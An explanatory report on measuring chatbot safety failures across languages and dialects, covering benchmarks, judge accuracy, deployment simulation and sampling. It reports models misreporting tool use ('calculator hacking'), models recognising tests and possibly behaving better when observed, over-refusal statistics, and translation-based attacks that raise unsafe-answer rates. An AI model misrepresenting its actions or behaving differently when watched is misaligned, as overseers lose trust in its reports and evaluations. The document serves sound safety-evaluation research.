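Harmless prompts, such as the benign twins that reveal over-refusal in MSafeTemp, also give a cleaner measure of comprehension. Across the eight models that *TukaBench* tested on harmless prompts, deflections averaged 13% in English, 18% in Swahili, 31% in Amharic and 38% in Yoruba. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, measures comprehension more directly. It reports the share of prompts that each model understood and uses it to interpret any language whose ASR is lower than in English.

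Models can fail to refuse harmful requests for reasons other than poor comprehension. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models in 23 languages. Refusals of harmful requests averaged 87.9% in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. In low-resource languages, the models' internal activity still carried a signal that a request was harmful, but the signal was weaker and less often reached the level associated with refusal. Such a model may understand a request well enough to answer it unsafely, so developers should count deflections instead of assuming that every missing refusal was a misunderstanding.

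### Local models with low attack success rates

*XL-SafetyBench* has 5,500 test cases for ten country–language pairs, such as India with Hindi and the UAE with Arabic. Of these, 4,500 are adversarial prompts about harms in each country, and the other 1,000 are everyday requests that contain a cultural mistake for the model to notice. For the adversarial prompts, it reports the ASR and a neutral-safe rate (NSR), which is the share of responses that are harmless only because they are irrelevant or incoherent. Responses counted in neither rate are refusals that recognise the harmful intent, termed "ideal safe".

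The ten leading international models had an NSR close to zero. Among 27 models built for particular countries, ASR and NSR were correlated at −0.81, so the models with fewer successful attacks tended to give more irrelevant or broken replies. *XL-SafetyBench* calls this "comprehension-masked safety".

The paper acknowledges that part of the correlation is arithmetic, because the three shares must add up to 100%. If three such shares varied by the same amount and no pair was more closely related than another, any two would have a correlation of −0.5. The results for individual models are better evidence. All seven country-specific models in the table have an ASR below 35%.

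| Model | Country | ASR (%) | NSR (%) | Ideal safe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | France | 8.0 | 62.9 | 29.1 |
| Teuken-7B | Germany | 17.6 | 54.4 | 28.0 |
| Kumru-2B | Türkiye | 17.6 | 44.7 | 37.7 |
| Param2-17B | India | 24.2 | 72.7 | 3.1 |
| SOLAR-100B | South Korea | 32.0 | 33.1 | 34.9 |
| Iberian-7B | Spain | 32.9 | 27.1 | 40.0 |
| Sarvam-105B | India | 34.7 | 1.6 | 63.7 |

Param2 properly refused only 3.1% of the harmful Hindi prompts, while Sarvam, the other Indian model, refused 63.7%. When Param2 gave a relevant reply, it was nearly always unsafe. Yet Param2 had the lower ASR, so a developer choosing between the two by ASR would pick it.

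The researchers had to exclude 100 of CroissantLLM's 450 responses, mostly because the prompts were too long for the model, so its results are less certain. Counting every excluded response from all the models as a successful attack barely changed the overall correlation (−0.79).

### Translating only part of a request

The studies so far mostly changed the language of whole prompts. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) translated only parts of them. They split each harmful request into what the user wants the model to do and the harmful content. A harmless request such as "Write a recipe for lentil soup" would split into "Write a recipe" and "lentil soup". They put each part into English, Chinese or Spanish, left the connecting words in English, and tested all nine combinations on 190 requests.

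The main comparison is between translating only the first part and translating only the harmful part into the same language. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model refused when the harmful part stayed in English.

| Model | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +5.3 | +5.3 |
| DeepSeek | +5.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | +13.7 | +2.6 |

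Only Mistral's Spanish result remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. For Mistral, translating the harmful part instead of the first part also raised the rate of unsafe answers, from 11.6% to 22.6%.

Two mixed prompts with the same languages can therefore get different results depending on which words are in which language. But the harmful part was usually longer, averaging 14.3 characters in Chinese compared with about 6 for the first part, so the amount of translated text may explain some of the difference. The study provides no direct evidence about Hindi. Zhou and colleagues also excluded 110 of the 300 sampled requests because the parts were hard to separate or a prompt failed an automatic check.

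Gemini's results do not seem to be due to misunderstanding the prompts. When Zhou and colleagues separately asked it to state what each prompt requested, it recovered both parts for 70.4% of the prompts. Among requests it understood in both versions, the difference was 4.6 points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese, close to the original 5.3.

The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Zhou and colleagues counted any response that declined, deflected or gave a safety warning instead of the requested content as a refusal. *TukaBench* would label some of these responses as deflected, so the two studies' refusal rates aren't comparable. Gemini returned ten empty replies in the main test, and counting them as non-refusals instead of missing data would have inflated the two Gemini differences by 1.0 and 1.5 points.

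Replacing the judge mostly changed the overall rate of harm and had little effect on comparisons between prompts. In a pilot, one judge rated 6.4% of Gemini's answers unsafe and another rated 17.4% unsafe, but the estimated effect of translating the harmful part was similar (11.5 and 9.9 points). That is good enough for comparing prompts but not for forecasting harm, which requires an accurate overall rate.

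### Checking the judge in each language

A language model that judges responses may be as weak in a language as the model it is testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes an exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with more than 6,000 prompts translated into ten languages. The automated judge differed from human experts most in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has plenty of training text, so a developer can't assume a judge is reliable in every well-resourced language.

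*TukaBench* is unusually open about this problem. The table shows how often three judges matched the majority label from three native speakers. It also shows how many of the 250 responses per language all three speakers labeled differently.

| Language | GPT-4.1 (%) | Gemini 3.5 (%) | Opus 5 (%) | Three-way splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8 | 75.3 | 72.0 | 10 |
| Hausa | 69.5 | 75.7 | 73.6 | 8 |
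| Chichewa | 66.1 | 71.2 | 67.6 | 14 |
| Yoruba | 60.6 | 67.3 | 69.0 | 13 |
| Igbo | 57.8 | 64.7 | 67.1 | 4 |
| Amharic | 57.0 | 62.6 | 60.1 | 36 |

In Amharic, the responses were hard to classify, since people also split three ways on 14% of them. People almost never split three ways in Igbo, so the low agreement more likely reflects the judges' weakness in the language. The agreement percentages exclude three-way splits, so they somewhat overstate how well the judges did across all responses.

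Judge error may also have lowered the benchmark's reported ASRs. For the five models that people checked, GPT-4.1 labelled an average of 18% of the African-language responses as jailbroken, while native speakers labelled 33% of their sample as jailbroken. The native speakers saw only 50 of the prompts, which may have been harder than average, but their rate was higher than GPT-4.1's for all five models. Publishing GPT-4.1's rate on those 50 prompts would show how much of the gap comes from the judge.

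Other studies report higher agreement. In *XL-SafetyBench*, GPT-5.2 agreed with human annotators on 82.9% of 700 adversarial responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. That figure pools seven countries and excludes France, Indonesia and Türkiye. The annotators decided only whether a response was unsafe, so their labels don't test whether the judge can distinguish refusals from irrelevant replies, which the NSR depends on. *XL-SafetyBench* also reports that the correlation between ASR and NSR persisted in 1,000 simulations with randomly flipped labels, but notes that this doesn't rule out systematic errors, such as classifying broken Turkish as a refusal.

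In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a study of misinformation, LLM judges typically agreed with people on more than 85% of responses but did notably worse in Igbo. A single agreement rate for all languages would have hidden that gap, and *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists several studies that report only such a rate.

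Agreement between judges cannot replace human labels. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a test of five judges in 25 languages, where Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, averaged only about 0.3. High raw agreement can also be misleading. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges often agree because they give nearly every response the same label. If 2% of responses are unsafe, a judge that always answers "safe" agrees with people 98% of the time but misses every unsafe response.

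A developer therefore needs two numbers for each language and dialect. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe responses that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of safe responses that it leaves alone. A practical way to measure them has four steps:

1. Sample the model's real test responses in each language, including many that the judge flagged and many that it didn't.
2. Have at least two native speakers label each response without seeing the judge's verdict. They should use the dialect themselves, since annotators who don't may mistake harmless phrases for abuse. They should also mark refusals, misunderstandings and broken text separately.
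3. Have the speakers settle their disagreements, and record how often they disagreed at first.
4. Compute sensitivity and specificity for each language. If flagged responses are overrepresented in the sample, weight the results to match their real share.

An audit by Zhou and colleagues shows why a judge's sensitivity and specificity both matter. Two people labelled 185 responses and marked 15 as unsafe in their final labels. The main judge flagged 20, including 14 of those 15 and 6 that the people had marked safe. Its sensitivity was therefore 14/15, or 93%, and its specificity was 164/170, or 96%. It agreed with the people on 96% of the responses, but its count of unsafe responses was a third too high.

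### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the developer knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate the true rate of unsafe responses:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. The judge flags some unsafe responses (sensitivity × true rate) and some safe ones ((1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)). Setting the sum of these two terms equal to the observed rate and solving for the true rate gives the formula.

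Suppose that 0.7% of responses are unsafe, the same as the average share of hateful tweets in HateDay, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. Out of 100,000 responses:

- 700 are unsafe, and the judge flags 560 of them.
- 99,300 are safe, and the judge wrongly flags 1,986 of them.

The judge flags 2,546 responses, or 2.55%, which is more than three times the true rate. Only 22% of the flags are correct. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.0255 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.7%.

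The same judge can understate a high rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the error changes direction at a certain true rate. This judge overstates rates below 9.1% and understates rates above it. If the true ASR on a benchmark were 20%, the judge would report 17.6%. Without correction, it could therefore understate the ASR on a benchmark while greatly overstating a low rate of harm in deployment.

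Suppose, for illustration, that the true rate of unsafe responses is 0.7% in both standard English and Singlish. The judge's sensitivity is 80% in both, but its specificity is 98% in standard English and 96% in Singlish.

| | Standard English | Singlish |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Rate the judge reports | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Corrected with each variety's own specificity | 0.7% | 0.7% |
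| Corrected with the English specificity | 0.7% | 3.2% |

Before correction, Singlish seems to have nearly twice the failure rate of standard English. If the developer measured the judge's specificity only in standard English and used it to correct both rates, the correction would widen the false gap, and Singlish would seem more than four times as risky. The distortion is smaller when failures are common. With a true rate of 10% in both, the measured rates would be 9.8% for standard English and 11.6% for Singlish.

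Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem when one correction was used for two models. Youden's J, a judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. One judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's biology answers and 0.38 on another's. In the biology test, a shared correction identified the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. Fiedler compared models rather than languages, but the same weakness applies to both because the formula divides by J, so a mismatch in the judge's error rates causes a larger error as the judge gets worse.

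The correction also needs many human labels when harm is rare. If people label 200 safe and 200 unsafe responses, uncertainty about the judge alone would put a margin of about ±2.3 points on a corrected ASR of 10%, which is tolerable for a benchmark. For a deployment rate of 0.7%, the margin would be about ±2.5 points, more than three times the rate. Narrowing it to ±0.2 points would take about 30,000 human-labelled safe responses in each language.

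## Measuring failures on real conversations

Even with a perfectly corrected judge, the developer would only know how often its model fails on test prompts. To learn how often the model fails in use, someone has to grade its replies to messages that people wrote for their own purposes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) forecasts how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave by testing them on conversations with older ones. This method, called deployment simulation, comes closer than any benchmark to measuring a deployment harm rate, but the paper reports no results by language in its main text or appendices.

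### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and delete the rest.
2. The new, unreleased model writes the next reply to each prefix.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
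4. A grading model labels each reply for every tracked category. The share of replies it flags is the forecast, and the researchers freeze both the forecast and the grading instructions.
5. After release, the same grader labels real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

A random sample of real conversations contains harmful and harmless requests in their natural proportions, so the developer doesn't need the separate estimate of exposure that the harm-rate formula requires. The sample also covers failures that occur when the user didn't ask for anything harmful.

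The simulation covers only one reply from the new model. The old model wrote the earlier replies in each prefix, and the user can't react to the new reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement. Simulating only one reply could matter more for mixed-language chats, because people may have mixed languages less with an old model that always answered in English than they would with a new one that answers in Hinglish.

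The data consist of about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of ChatGPT's reasoning model, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool returned.

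### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used "Challenging Prompts", a set of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For the other, they assumed that the new model's rates would match the previous model's.

When the real rate of a disallowed-content category changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Without the 1.5-fold cutoff, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

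The difficult prompts miss six of the 13 cases. Three of those misses concern extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any of the prompts, so the scores were tied at zero and could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the result is 9 of 10 against 7 of 10 for the difficult prompts, a much smaller advantage.

Across 60 combinations of category and model, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets their rough order right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, for example, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

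The simulation predicted more accurately than the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but a formal test showed no significant overall gain (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5. But nobody knows before release which categories will change, and choosing them afterwards guarantees that the previous rate, which amounts to a forecast of "no change", is wrong.

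The simulation gave better rate estimates than the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but this result is also fragile. The researchers filed their first forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, improved their method after the release, and filed new forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected errors in the figures for the two simpler forecasts. In the version filed before release, the simulation also did better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), and Williams and colleagues say the final result should not count as confirmatory.

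The forecasts for disallowed content also tended to be too low. Across the eleven categories, they added up to about 222 flags per 100,000 replies, while the actual total was 312. GPT-5.2's old rates add up to 242, which is slightly closer to the actual total.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies to its own real conversations, so that any difference from its real rates had to come from the test setup rather than a change in what users asked. The setup caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

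That is encouraging, since engineers can fix a setup. But the 2.5-fold figure comes from successive versions of one product. A company entering India for the first time would face a larger change in its users than OpenAI did between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Tools make the setup especially hard to reproduce, because web pages and files change. For coding work by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services. When a model was shown a real and a simulated conversation and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model lacked these aids. OpenAI has since included simulations of ChatGPT and internal traffic in its safety report on GPT-5.6, and a simulation of internal coding work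 in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### Difficult prompts as a forecast

Like the prompts in a red-team benchmark, the difficult prompts were chosen because they cause failures, so the study offers a rare chance to compare failure rates on such prompts with failure rates in use. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4. To forecast real rates from scores on the prompts, the researchers fitted a curve for each category to the scores and real rates of three earlier models. The last three columns are rates per 100,000 replies.

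| Category | Unsafe on difficult prompts (%) | Forecast from those prompts | Simulation | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5.7 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 16.9 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
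| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 1.3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The raw scores poorly predict which failures are common. GPT-5.4 failed on violence prompts more than twice as often as on sexual ones, but in deployment it produced disallowed sexual content eight times as often as disallowed violent content.

Forecasts from the difficult prompts were much more accurate after they were fitted to earlier models. Seven of the nine were within a factor of about two of the real rate. The other two, for non-violent wrongdoing and extremism, were too low by factors of about 16 and at least 30. In both categories, the model had not failed on any of the difficult prompts. A low failure rate on difficult prompts can therefore mean that the prompts no longer detect a failure that users still encounter.

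Williams and colleagues did not test translated prompts. Real users wrote both the difficult prompts and the prefixes in the simulation, so the comparison measures the effect of choosing prompts that cause failures but does not measure the effect of unnatural wording. A translated benchmark usually has both unnatural wording and prompts chosen to cause failures. It probably would not forecast better than the difficult prompts did, but nobody has run that comparison. The fitting also needs real failure rates from earlier models, which a company without Hinglish users doesn't have.

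### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in deployment. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the evidence, warns that tests may therefore misrepresent how models really behave. One remedy it lists is making tests more like deployment, which deployment simulation does by using real messages.

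To check the simulation method, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was real or a test. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the conversations in each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones (OpenAI, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). The model mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from people trying out the chatbot's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

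GPT-5.2 mentioned alignment tests unprompted far less often than it could recognise them when asked. Its reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of the samples from two groups of alignment tests. The rate in tests was at least 67 times the rate in real conversations.

If a model recognises a stilted Hindi prompt as a test and refuses for that reason, the attack success rate (ASR) will understate how often it fails on natural requests. Whether this happens is unknown, and the tests in the comparison covered scheming, cheating, coding, mathematics and question answering, but not translated harmful prompts. A developer could check with little effort by running the detector on its benchmark prompts and on real Hinglish messages about similar topics. If the detector can tell them apart, the developer could then test whether the model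 behaves differently when the prompts look natural. *StealthEval* provides a method for this, which uses a language model to rewrite test-like prompts so that they resemble real use.

### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can draw a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, whose users agreed to the public release of their chats. They took 100,000 random conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. They were right about which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time.

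This is a good result for conversations from 2023 and 2024 with much older models, but the average hides some large misses. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of forecasts fell within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most connected with tools and long tasks as in the rest. WildChat has few conversations of that kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

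Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with a fully synthetic test. They had 15 models from four companies respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of these models had published scores from Petri, a tool from Anthropic in which a language model invents long, high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97, although Petri's scenarios look nothing like ordinary chats.

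This is the best evidence so far that an artificial test can rank models the same way real conversations do. It has two weaknesses. Newer models tended to do better on both measures, so the rankings could agree simply because both separate old models from new ones. The agreement is also about overall misbehaviour, while the developer needs to rank languages within one model. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common faults such as making things up may drive both rankings, which would make the agreement less relevant to rare and serious harm.

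Neither publication gives WildChat results by language. But the conversations are public and only about half of the turns are in English, so outside researchers could repeat the analysis for each of the most common languages in the collection.

### What people ask for and what benchmarks contain

Researchers can also use WildChat to check whether a benchmark covers the right harms. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) combined two kinds of data in 17 languages to train PolyGuard, the guardrail that over-flagged harmless sentences in the tests of dialect and mixed text. About 1.47 million examples came from translating WildGuardMix, the English safety collection that MSafeTemp also draws on. Another 430,000 came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a second public collection of chatbot conversations.

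Non-violent crimes and hate were the most common harmful categories in the translated set, while sex crimes and sexual content were the most common in the real chats. The Hindi and Thai translations keep the English set's emphasis on non-violent crimes and hate, even if people in India and Thailand ask about sex more often.

Suppose that a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of requests about crime and hate and 10% of requests about sex. If the first kind makes up 80% of the benchmark and the second kind makes up the rest, the ASR is 3.6%. If the first kind makes up 30% of real harmful requests and the second kind again makes up the rest, the failure rate in use is 7.6%. The forecast would be less than half the actual rate even if every translated prompt sounded natural. Reweighting the benchmark's categories to match real traffic would fix this error, provided that the benchmark has enough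 prompts in the categories that people use most.

The comparison is only approximate. GPT-4o alone labelled the real chats, while several models labelled the English originals of the translated set, with a tie-breaker that tended to find more harm. Kumar and colleagues also pool all the languages, so their results don't show whether Hindi speakers ask for different things than Swedish speakers do.

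They also trained separate filters on each kind of data. On a benchmark translated from the same English collection, the version of PolyGuard trained on translations scored 85.0 (F1) and the version trained only on real chats scored 64.7. On one group of other datasets, both versions scored 74.6. On a second group, which measured recall, the version trained on real chats scored 82.3 and the version trained on translations scored 79.8. A developer with only the translated benchmark would have rejected the filter trained on real chats, even though it did at least as well on the other datasets. Those datasets aren't random samples of chats either, and several are translations, so they can't show which filter would do better in use.

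Kumar and colleagues ran eleven filters on English, translated and machine-mixed versions of the Aegis safety dataset. On the mixed version, ten of the eleven scored between their English and translated results. This supports the guess that mixed text is harder to handle than English but easier than a full translation, though only for detecting harm in machine-generated mixtures. It doesn't show that a chatbot's failure rate on real Hinglish would also fall in between.

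### Why small languages are hard to measure

Suppose that 0.5% of the 1.3 million conversations, or 6,500, were in Hinglish. If the grader found no failures of a particular kind in them, the true rate could still be well above zero.

A simple rule gives the upper limit. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no failures is approximately:

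upper limit = 3 / n

This is the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 6,500 conversations, the limit is 3/6,500, or about 46 per 100,000.

In practice the limit would be higher, because the 1.3 million conversations come from four models. The table gives the limit for each sample, again assuming 0.5% of conversations are in Hinglish.

| Sample | Conversations | In Hinglish | Upper limit after zero failures (per 100,000) |
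|---|---|---|---|
| All four models | 1,300,000 | 6,500 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 700,000 | 3,500 | 86 |
| Each earlier model | 200,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| WildChat sample | 100,000 | 500 | 600 |

GPT-5.4's real failure rate was below 46 per 100,000 in nine of the eleven disallowed-content categories, so finding no failures in 6,500 Hinglish conversations would not show that Hinglish speakers are as safe as the average user in those categories. For self-harm, the overall rate was 3.7 per 100,000. If the Hinglish rate were ten times as high, the sample would still have a 9% chance of containing no failures.

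OpenAI says that its method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For a language with 0.5% of the traffic, the equivalent limit is once in 1,000 messages. The limit would be higher still, at about 9 in 1,000, for the 335 mixed Korean and English conversations that Oh and colleagues found in WildChat.

The overall failure rate also barely changes when a small language group has a much higher rate. For illustration, if 99.5% of conversations are in English and fail at a rate of 40 per 100,000, and the other 0.5% are in Hinglish and fail at 400 per 100,000, the combined rate is 41.8. The tenfold higher rate for Hinglish speakers raises the overall rate by less than 5%, much less than the simulation's usual error.

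The rule of three also holds only if the grader never misses a failure. If the grader catches only 80% of Hinglish failures, the limit for 6,500 conversations rises from 46 to about 58 per 100,000. Step five of the simulation would not reveal the problem, because the same grader labels the replies before and after release. If that grader can't read Hinglish slang, the forecast could match the later measurement while both are far below the true rate.

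The rule also requires the conversations to be independent. A developer learns less from 500 conversations with one user, or from ten regenerated replies to one prefix, than from the same number of independent conversations. The same is true of many versions of one benchmark request.

Finding a difference between languages takes more data than ruling out a very high rate. If the overall rate is 40 per 100,000, a developer needs about 25,000 Hinglish conversations for an 80% chance of detecting that the Hinglish rate is twice as high.

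### Sampling a small language more heavily

The shortage comes partly from how developers sample conversations. A large service may have millions of Hinglish conversations a month but grade only a few thousand of them, because it samples all its traffic evenly. In stratified sampling, the developer divides the traffic into groups, or strata, decides how many conversations to draw from each, and then weights each group's result by its real share of traffic.

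As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer can grade 100,000 conversations, and 99.5% of its traffic is in English and 0.5% in Hinglish. A sample proportional to traffic would contain 500 Hinglish conversations, but the developer could choose to grade 40,000 Hinglish conversations instead.

| | English | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Conversations graded | 60,000 | 40,000 |
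| Failures found | 24 | 80 |
| Failure rate | 0.04% | 0.20% |

The developer now has a usable Hinglish failure rate, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.04 points. An even sample would probably have contained about one Hinglish failure. In exchange, the margin for English grows from about ±0.012 to ±0.016 points.

Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of traffic gives an overall rate of 99.5% × 0.04% + 0.5% × 0.20% = 0.041%. Dividing the 104 failures by the 100,000 sampled conversations would give 0.104%, about two and a half times the correct rate, because Hinglish makes up 40% of the sample but only 0.5% of the traffic.

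The same principle works for rare harms. Williams and colleagues propose oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling, though they haven't tested this. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes the general method, which is to sample from inputs where the rare event is more common and reweight the results to get an unbiased estimate. Angell and colleagues applied it to a model's answers instead of its inputs.

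A developer could, for example, use a lightweight filter to flag the 1% of conversations that look most dangerous and grade all of them. The developer still has to grade a random sample of the rest, because filters miss harm in dialect and mixed-language text. Out of a million conversations, that might mean grading the 10,000 flagged ones and 10,000 of the other 990,000. Each failure found in the random sample represents 99 failures, so finding two instead of one would add 99 to the estimate. If the filter works poorly in Hinglish, most Hinglish failures will be among the unflagged conversations and the estimate will be very noisy. Grading only the flagged conversations would leave those failures out of the estimate and make it look more certain than it is.

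### Finding the mixed-language conversations

To sample Hinglish more heavily, the developer has to find it among millions of conversations. A program that labels each conversation with a single language will label Hinglish as English, Hindi or something else, depending on the spelling and on which language most of the words come from.

Small error rates in identifying the language matter a great deal when few conversations are in Hinglish, just as a judge's false alarms matter when harm is rare. Suppose a program recognises 80% of Hinglish conversations and mislabels only 0.5% of English ones as Hinglish. In 100,000 conversations with the same shares as before, it labels 400 of the 500 Hinglish conversations correctly but also labels about 498 English ones as Hinglish, so more than half of the "Hinglish" group is English. If the true failure rates are 0.20% for Hinglish and 0.04% for English,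 the measured rate for this group is 0.11%, and most of the difference between the languages disappears.

The fifth of conversations that the program misses is also unlikely to be a random sample, because the program will probably miss the most casual spellings and the messages with only a few Hindi words. If the model fails more often on casual spelling, the measured failure rate will be too low even after the developer removes the English conversations by hand.

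A better approach is to have Hinglish speakers check random samples from every group, including the conversations that the program labeled as English or Hindi. The developer can then estimate the true Hinglish share, which is needed to calculate the weights, and the failure rate for the Hinglish conversations that the program missed. The developer should also label the language of each message, to avoid counting a conversation as English when the user switched to Hindi for the harmful request.

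### Consent and privacy

Measuring failures on real conversations means using messages that people didn't write for a safety test. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They automatically removed identifying information and published only aggregate results. They also excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, and traffic from OpenAI's coding tool and developer interface.

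Each of these choices protects somebody or simplifies the work, but it also changes what the sample represents. People may well use Temporary Chats for the subjects they find most embarrassing or dangerous, which matter most to a safety forecast. If Hinglish speakers turn off data sharing more often than English speakers, their share of the sample will be smaller than their share of the users. The developer can correct that share with total traffic counts, but weighting cannot recover what people who opted out asked about. WildChat's users had to agree to have their conversations published, not just shared with the developer, so people with something to hide had good reason to stay away.

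Privacy is harder to protect in languages with few speakers. A village name, an unusual job and a few words of a local dialect may be enough to identify someone in a small community, even without their name or an account number. Software that removes names may also work less well on romanised or mixed text, so the developer should test it on each language form before anyone reads the conversations.

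Native speakers have to read some of these chats to check the judge, and in a small community a reader might know the writer. Using reviewers who live elsewhere would reduce that risk, but they may not know current local slang. The developer can instead have local speakers label short extracts rather than whole conversations, although this removes context that sometimes determines whether a message is harmful.

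## Testing the forecast and reporting it

A developer with enough natural Hinglish requests can check whether its benchmark would have predicted the model's failures on them. To find out whether the benchmark would also work for the next model or language, researchers need to repeat the check with several models and language forms. No published study seems to have done this.

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026, *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*) reviews 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety. Mustafa and Wu call it an open empirical question whether better benchmark design makes deployed systems measurably safer. Only one of the 27, S-Eval, had any reported validation in production. A company had used it for automated testing at scale, which does not show that its scores matched the harm users experienced.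 S-Eval does not account for dialect or code-switching, and neither do 17 of the other 26 safety benchmarks.

These counts are approximate. A second rater rescored 12 of the benchmarks, and agreement was weakest on the criteria that matter most here: dialect and code-switching (kappa = 0.21) and relevance to deployment (kappa = 0.18). Mustafa and Wu then made their definitions more precise and rescored the whole set.

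The study closest to the missing one, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), compares prompts rather than failures. It measures how similar two English benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, are to 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. On one word-based measure, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. But most real queries are harmless, so harmful prompts should differ from them. Kaur acknowledges this and knows of no large public collection of real adversarial requests to use instead.

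HateDay compared outcomes for hate speech detectors, and Sheahan and Carroll compared them for invented scenarios and WildChat conversations. Neither study shows whether translated prompts predict how a chatbot's failures vary across languages.

### A design that would answer the question

1. Researchers choose, for example, six models and eight language forms: English, Singlish, Hindi in its own script, romanised Hindi, Hinglish, Taglish, standard Arabic and Arabizi.
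2. They prepare the synthetic prompts and keep translated, localised and machine-mixed versions as separate sets.
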